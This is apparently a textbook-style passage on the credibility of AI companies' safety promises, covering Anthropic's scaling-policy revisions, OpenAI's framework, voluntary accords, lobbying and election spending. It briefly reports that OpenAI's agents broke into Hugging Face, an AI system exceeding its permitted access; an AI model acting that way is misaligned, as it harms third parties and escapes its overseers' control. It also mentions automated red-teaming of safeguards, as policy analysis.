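Outsiders can rarely see how much a developer spends on safety, so they often have to rely on its promises. A promise can narrow the developer gap if rivals believe it and restrain themselves in response. AI companies have made many such promises since 2023, and have kept some, weakened others and withdrawn a few.

### What makes a promise credible

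A credible promise is specific, checkable, harmful to the company if broken, and hard to rewrite. If a company promises only to test its models responsibly, nobody can show that it broke its word, because almost any test would count. A promise to let an outside laboratory test every new model for 30 days before release is more specific, and outsiders can check it if the laboratory is free to publish what it finds. But the company may still skip the test unless skipping it would hurt its business, for instance because customers could then cancel their contracts. And if the company can rewrite the promise a week before a launch, it can avoid that penalty without breaking its word.

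But a specific promise can become outdated as the technology changes, and a company that can't revise it may have to keep running tests that no longer reveal anything.

### Promises that depend on rivals

An unconditional promise holds whatever competitors do. A conditional commitment holds only if they act likewise. Suppose two companies each promise to slow down, and they earn the following amounts, with the first company's earnings listed first:

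| | Second company slows | Second company races |
|---|---|---|
| **First company slows** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **First company races** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Without a penalty, both companies race. Racing earns a company an extra 2 if its rival slows and an extra 3 if its rival races. A penalty for breaking the promise, such as a fine or lost customers, can change this:

| Cost of breaking the promise | Unconditional promise | Conditional commitment |
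|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken whatever the rival does | Broken even if the rival slows |
| 2.5 | Kept only if the rival slows | Kept if the rival slows |
| 4 | Kept whatever the rival does | Kept if the rival slows |

If breaking an unconditional promise to slow down costs a company 4, the company keeps the promise even when its rival races, and earns nothing. Few companies would knowingly accept that risk. A commitment to slow down only if the rival does removes the risk, and any cost above 2 is enough to make the company keep its word when the rival slows.

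But conditional commitments can fail without anyone breaking them. If each company expects the other to race, both race. Each company also has to know what the other is doing. If a company will slow down only when it is 90% sure that its rival has slowed, and the evidence never makes it more than 70% sure, the commitment never takes effect.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

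In a post about the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that the policy would push its staff to finish safeguards in time and that other companies would adopt similar policies. It also hoped to use evidence that a model had reached a dangerous level to persuade governments and competitors to act too.

Some of this happened. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and found the cost reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's. But it proved hard to tell whether a model had reached a given capability level. Once Claude models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory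 trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments also moved more slowly than the company had hoped.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records several revisions to the policy. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. In May 2025, the month the third level of safeguards took effect, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from that level's security standard. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may well be right, but the timing shows how easily a company can relax a standard just before it has to meet it.

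The larger change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy says the company "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally. It justifies the change with a collective-action argument. Total risk depends on many developers, and if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

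Some of the safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to achieve alone. The February post cites a RAND report which found that the highest of its security standards, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, cannot currently be met and will probably require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to pause until it had such security could have had to pause indefinitely.

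The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that pausing alone is useless. In Gan's race model, one developer's restraint helps, though much less than a common rule would.

### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the new policy contains conditional commitments. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could automate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
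|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

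No row covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is when a developer has the most to lose by slowing down, and when the race models predict the most risk-taking. Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other situations. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, goes slightly further, saying the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic's policy page still listed that version as current on December 2.

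The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In version 3.4, it qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling is a demanding test. If a year's progress normally equals a ninefold increase in computing power, it would have to equal about an 81-fold increase.

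The July revision also clarified that AI progress at a constant speed would not meet this second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic explains that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. That start is difficult to define, as Anthropic acknowledges, but the company both writes the definition and decides whether its models have met it.

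The policy provides for some outside review. Version 3.4 calls for a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. These reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential details.

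Anthropic can rewrite the policy more easily than it can ignore it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but there is no waiting period, and nobody outside the company can veto the changes.

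Some of Anthropic's promises don't depend on competitors, including a promise to maintain or improve existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The company also sets public goals that aren't binding. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic achieved one on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards. The goal was for the system to match or outdo the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses. A company can therefore meet a non-binding goal, although Anthropic both set this one and judged the result.

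### Did Anthropic break its word?

*Time* magazine reported version 3.0 as Anthropic dropping its flagship safety pledge. Critics reasonably object that a promise to pause is most valuable when competitors won't pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because that situation looked likely. Anyone who took a job at the company or argued for lighter regulation because of the pledge had relied on a promise that Anthropic could easily withdraw.

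The dispute later widened. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document. It argues that keeping the old structure but defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily would have undermined the policy's purpose. The earlier promise also had an exception. A footnote in version 2.0, from October 2024, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

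"Withdrew" is more accurate than "broke", since the company says it changed the promise before having to act on it. But the difference hardly matters to a competitor deciding whether to slow down, because in the payoff table a company that can withdraw its promise without penalty is in the same position as one that can break it without penalty.

### OpenAI's framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It calls for safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in any of these areas, and also during development if the capability is "Critical".

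The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

Under this clause, OpenAI's requirements apply until a competitor behaves badly, whereas the promise in Anthropic's appendix to match its competitors, with delay if necessary, applies only once they all behave well. The difference matters because evidence about competitors is usually incomplete. If nobody can tell how careful a rival is, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place and Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't take effect.

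That advantage is worth little if the requirements are weak. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, published in September 2025, examined what the framework obliges OpenAI to do. It sorted the provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action, and compared the risks they cover with a large catalogue of AI risks. It found that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of those risks, encourages the release of systems with "Medium" capability to cause severe harm, and lets the chief executive approve the release of more dangerous ones.

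The study analysed OpenAI's policy, not its conduct, so it can't show that the company releases dangerous models. A company with a weak policy may still be careful. But customers and competitors who want assurance about a future decision can rely only on the policy, and a chief executive who can approve exceptions to it faces the same commercial pressure it is meant to counter.

### Scoring the pledges of 2023 and 2024

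In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and researching risks to society. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

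OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was slightly above half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The scores are better evidence that the commitments were hard to check than that security was poor, because a company that scored zero may have good security that it doesn't describe. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that companies that make public commitments also disclose how they are meeting them, in a way that others can verify. This is harder for security, since a full description could help a thief, but an independent inspector could confirm that protections exist without publishing the details.

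The commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding on paper. Sixteen companies initially agreed to publish safety frameworks defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published them. It used 65 criteria from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52%.

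The two studies measure different things, so their scores aren't comparable. Companies could satisfy much of the Seoul pledge by publishing a framework, and Stelling and colleagues graded how good the frameworks were, not whether companies followed them. The 52% figure suggests that competition wasn't the only obstacle, since at least one rival had already adopted each of the missing practices. It also suggests that companies would still fall well short of the standards in other dangerous industries if they adopted all of one another's practices.

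### Promises about ethics

Ethical promises have been just as easy to withdraw. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone project, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead AI development.

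Google's original promise was fairly specific, and an outsider could have checked at least some military contracts, but nothing prevented Google from rewriting it. The collective-action argument is also weaker for this promise than for a pause. If Google declines to build a weapon, a competitor may build it instead, but Google has still kept its promise not to take part. Its value to the employees who demanded it did not depend entirely on what other companies did.

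Companies often cite an ethics team as evidence of their commitment, but they can disband one more quickly than they can change a published principle. Platformer reported that Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, while it was adding OpenAI's technology to its products. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in 2022. Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its rules on responsible AI. In November 2023, Meta broke up its responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI work.

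In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that share. The promise was unusually specific, but outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping it while the team existed.

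Closing an ethics team doesn't by itself show that a company is doing less ethics work, because the staff may continue it elsewhere in the company. But *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons for doubt. It draws on interviews with people responsible for AI ethics at technology companies, who struggled to get ethics prioritised over product launches. Their results were hard to measure, but their companies rewarded measurable results. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues whose help they needed. Spreading ethics staff across product teams could bring them closer to decisions, but it could also make all three problems worse.

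### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, leaders of several AI companies called for a slower pace of development. The most prominent was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His plan had three steps, which he restates in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
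2. Democratic governments and the industry together govern the pace of AI development.
3. The United States seeks safety cooperation with China while keeping its limits on exports of AI technology.

Anthropic committed on its own to using the evaluators, and Amodei reports that they have started. Their work makes the company's other promises easier to check, but Aswad questions whether the arrangement will create meaningful oversight (*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, 2026). That depends partly on who chooses the evaluators and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

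Under this plan, a company can't commit to the pace on its own, because pacing is meant to slow every company. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that companies were also discussing a shared standards body. Some critics suspect that pacing would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

Amodei believes that a careful company can also improve its rivals' behaviour by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He writes that once a few had done so, other companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. The spread of safety policies after 2023 gives this some support. The effect should be strongest for practices that attract staff and cost little, and weakest for long delays that lose customers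 to competitors. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

His November essay goes further and proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Nolan reports that the speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint the company would accept if its competitors had to accept it too.

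Anthropic also announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it might extend the delay in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Nolan adds that the company is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

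None of the situations in the policy's appendix appears to have required this delay. Amodei called it proactive, so it supports the company's argument that it may do more than it has promised. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which may mean that investors didn't expect a short delay to do much damage, or may reflect rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough that had circulated over the weekend. Competitors can't rely on this kind of restraint, because Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

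Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters for how long any pause should last, because six weeks may be plenty if safety mainly requires careful work on known problems, but far too little if nobody yet knows how to solve them.

### The White House accord

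On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, run by staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems
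- internal audits of those controls
- audits by independent outsiders
- a board committee that reviews reports on how well the controls are working

*Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describe the accord's commitments as voluntary. The accord is one page long and names no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) ends its summary of the terms with "police yourselves".

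The layers could still be useful. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company had ignored them. The company might have acted sooner if staff had been authorized to stop the tests, or if a board committee had read the warnings. An outside auditor could also give each developer better evidence about its rivals, which conditional commitments require.

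Much depends on what the auditors examine. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could pass every audit by setting itself easy standards. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

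These assessments disagree more about what should follow the accord than about its text. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start, and Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. However, Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

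The accord is partly checkable but not very specific, and it sets no penalty for breaking it. In Gan's model, it also leaves the incentive to race unchanged. Its main achievement may be that six competitors made the same promise on the same day, which gives each less reason to fear that it is acting alone.

### Can consumer law enforce a promise?

A voluntary promise may become enforceable once a company makes it publicly. US law bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. In 2019, for example, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC alleged that it had violated an earlier settlement by deceiving users about their control over their personal data.

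Duball points out that Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. But the commission had already begun an inquiry that summer. CBS News reported in October 2026, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the FTC was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. These demands do not establish that either company broke the law.

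In a case about safety promises, the commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which is easier for a claim that a chatbot keeps conversations private than for a claim about catastrophic risk. The case would also depend on the promise's wording. A company that promises an outside audit of every model and then skips one has made a false statement, but it has promised much less if it calls something a goal or reserves the right to change its policy. Anthropic, for example, states that its roadmap goals are "not hard commitments". A company that openly withdraws a promise before breaking it may not have deceived anyone.

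Enforcement could also discourage companies from promising anything. Suppose a safety promise would bring in $10 million of extra business, and breaking it would cost $200 million. A careful company with a 2% chance of breaking it expects to lose $4 million in penalties, so it makes the promise. A careless one with a 10% chance expects to lose $20 million, so it doesn't. The penalty is useful here because customers can tell the two companies apart by which one made the promise.

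Ambitious goals are different, because even a careful company may fail to reach them. When Anthropic announced its goal for finding weaknesses automatically, it said it was only moderately confident of success. If it had put its chance of failure at 40%, the same penalty would have meant an expected loss of $80 million, giving it a strong reason not to announce the goal. Regulators could reduce this problem by punishing false progress reports instead of honest failures.

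A law can also require companies to publish commitments. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish and justify any significant change within 30 days, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. Each developer also still writes its own framework, so a company worried about penalties can comply by promising less.

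## How industry influence affects which view prevails

A law can require more of companies than they would promise voluntarily, but companies lobby over its requirements. Olson's theory suggests that they should usually get their way, because a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than a public whose members each have little at stake. In practice, the results have been mixed. AI companies and investors have funded campaigns on opposite sides, and the side that wanted lighter regulation did badly in the 2026 US midterm elections.

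### Lobbying for a public good

Suppose a safety rule would cost four developers $500 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. Its total benefit of $3 billion would exceed its total cost of $2 billion, so the rule is worth having. A $5 million lobbying campaign could lower the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. That is worth $50 million to each developer, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. An equally effective $5 million campaign for the rule would be worth $300 million to the public but only $1 to each person, so no individual would pay for it.

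People benefit from a campaign for a public good whether or not they help pay for it, so the campaign is itself a public good. Supporters therefore have to overcome the free-rider problem in funding the campaign before the government can solve the one in supplying the good. Olson thought large groups managed this mainly by offering members benefits that outsiders couldn't get, such as a union's insurance. A donor with an unusually large stake or fortune can also fund a campaign alone, and much of the campaign for AI safety rules relies on such donors.

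Developers can benefit from some safety rules. In the earlier example of four developers, raising their total safety spending from 1 to 16 increased their combined net benefit from 7 to 16. Beyond that point the benefit declines, and it returns to 7 when spending reaches 49. The developers would therefore prefer any rule between 1 and 49 to no rule, but they would lobby for 16 and oppose the level of 100 that is best for society. A company that calls for regulation and then fights a strict bill may be acting consistently.

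### What companies spend on lobbying

US companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

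AI developers are catching up with older companies. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report, gives these figures for the first half of 2026:

| | Federal lobbying | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Little change from recent years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Little change from recent years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
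| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

Federal lobbying is a small expense for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. They have spent about $37 million on it since the start of 2024, less than a tenth of one percent of the $41 billion that the American AI market earned in 2025 alone.

The lobbying totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for. Some election spending supports AI regulation, and some lobbying money probably does too, since Anthropic spends more on lobbying than OpenAI and has supported several safety bills. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was therefore wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

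### Election spending

Two networks of AI super PACs formed before the 2026 midterms, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
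| **Main backers** | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| **Competitive general-election races** | Lost all three it entered | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million of spending by groups that wanted light regulation and $44.4 million by groups that wanted more. The second figure includes populist groups, funded partly by teachers' unions and technology workers, which attacked candidates they saw as friendly to the industry. Another tracker puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Donors gave much more than the groups spent on candidates. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts over $180 million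 from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals to super PACs and to non-profits that needn't name their donors. Anthropic gave $40 million to one such non-profit, linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it was spent on elections.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the risks of the most powerful models. He ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts their combined spending at $21.3 million, about two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

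After that race the networks pulled back. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers he interviewed thought the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

The defeats are limited evidence of how much influence the money has, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and many of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Some of the money may also work by deterrence. Leading the Future copied the methods of a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished opponents in 2024, and a legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may decide not to write a bill. Election results wouldn't show that effect. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and plans to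 compete in 2028.

### Research money and jobs

Companies also affect which problems researchers study. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took industry jobs in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Those who stay in universities often depend on companies for computing power or access to models.

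An employer can also object to its own researchers' findings. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Her new institute started with $3.7 million from charitable foundations, not much more than OpenAI and Anthropic now spend on lobbying in one quarter.

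Safety research outside companies has richer funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. His investment makes it harder to distinguish the industry's money from money meant to restrain the industry, though it doesn't mean that he funds safety research to help Anthropic.

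Staff also move between companies and governments. Michael Kratsios went from Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, to running the White House science office, and Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. Among safety researchers, Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, joined the American AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of its British counterpart. Governments need people who understand the technology, and most of those people have worked for a developer. Even if they don't favour their old employers, they may influence policy because they are more familiar with some risks than others. For example, a former developer is more likely to have worked on jailbreaks than on cases where an AI system rejects a job application.

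### Who backed which bills

| Measure | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Elon Musk, and Anthropic cautiously after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025, rejected) | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to the Financial Times | Anthropic |
| California's SB 53 (2025, passed) | Anthropic | OpenAI sought an easier way to comply |
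| New York's RAISE Act (2025, passed) | OpenAI and Anthropic, by the time it was signed | Leading the Future |
| FRONTIER Act (2026, proposed in Congress) | OpenAI | |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although some of the richest companies in the world had lobbied for the ban. Olson's argument that small groups with concentrated interests prevail over the wider public applies least when a question gets this much attention, because a politician who sides with a few companies may then lose more votes than their money can win back. It should apply most to the details of policy, which almost nobody outside the companies follows.

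A company's position can be hard to determine. OpenAI spoke in favour of the RAISE Act while a network partly funded by its president was preparing to spend millions against one of the Act's authors. Rubio-Licht reported in September 2026 that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act. That support came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when some new federal rule had become more likely. Supporting a bill it could accept may have been the best way to avoid a harsher one.

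### Do big developers want rules that hurt small ones?

Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the industry instead of the public. In 2026 Ben Horowitz and Cory Doctorow, a writer who has long campaigned against technology monopolies, both argued that large developers favour safety rules because the rules burden smaller rivals. Horowitz is paying for a campaign against regulation, while Doctorow wants governments to curb the large companies' power.

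A large developer can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, because a fixed cost it can easily afford may close a smaller rival, as with the start-up in Nairobi. If a testing rule costs the large developer $20 million a year, but the customers of a rival that closed bring it $50 million in extra profit, it gains $30 million, even if the tests prevent no accidents.

Protecting large developers from competition can explain a rule only if small developers have to follow it. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Neither would force a start-up with ten employees to close. Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, though they should have welcomed it if such rules protected large developers. Critics can still reply that a rule could hurt start-ups by leading large companies to stop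 releasing the free models that start-ups build on, and that the thresholds may later be lowered.

Horowitz also has a financial interest in the outcome, because his firm invests in AI companies, including OpenAI, and would gain from lighter rules. Both super PAC networks depend on people who expect to make money from AI, so financial motives can't settle which side is right.

Better evidence would come from observing what a company does when its interests and its stated reasons point in different directions:

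| What to check | Sincere support | Self-serving support |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears most of the cost | The company itself | Its smaller rivals |
| Exemptions for small developers | Accepts them | Tries to remove them |
| Amendments it requests in private | Match its public statements | Weaken its own duties |
| Change in its market position | Keeps the same policy | Changes policy to suit |

Some of this evidence already exists. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license powerful models. A month later *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to make its AI Act less demanding for companies like itself. That fits the third row of the right-hand column. Anthropic's record is mixed: it has supported rules that bind it and exempt small companies, but it also asked California to remove powers from SB 1047 that would have let the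 state act before any harm occurred. It also supports limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back Chinese rivals whether or not the limits made anyone safer.

A company can also be both sincere and self-interested. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic example in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more that day. The bootleggers' motives didn't determine whether a ban was a good idea, but their involvement was a reason to check its details for provisions that favoured them. The same applies to a safety bill that an AI developer helped to write.

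### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Industry influence is also part of a long dispute between researchers in AI safety and AI ethics. Gebru and others argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, and that this suits the companies responsible. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles and interviews. Talk of extinction supposedly has four effects:

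- It attracts hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- It helps companies turn public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

If it does all this, the argument goes, it distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues think most of these claims lack support. They attribute the rise in investment to ChatGPT, and point out that executives in the tobacco and energy industries dominated debates too, usually by playing risks down. They add that attention isn't a fixed quantity, since someone who starts to worry about AI may worry about several of its risks. They concede that there could be some distraction. For example, a regulator who worries about bias might want developers to clean their training data, which may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

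One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. The paper also cites President Biden's executive order on AI as proof that politicians still cared about bias and fraud, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the month the paper appeared. Extinction warnings had little to do with the revocation, so it doesn't support the argument that they distract from present harms, but it does show that concern for those harms can collapse for other reasons.

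Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and rated how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In every condition, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

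This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about other risks. But most critics are more concerned about ministers, journalists and funders, who have a fixed number of hours, pages or pounds, than about survey participants who have just read a headline. A minister who spends two days at a summit on superintelligence can't spend them on welfare algorithms. A better test would track whether parliamentary questions and research grants on bias fell over several years when those on catastrophe rose.

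### How far apart the two fields are

Whether governments listen to safety or ethics researchers matters more because the two groups mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label each paper as safety, ethics or mixed, labelled authors by their papers, and mapped who had written with whom. 83.1% of collaborations were between authors with the same label.

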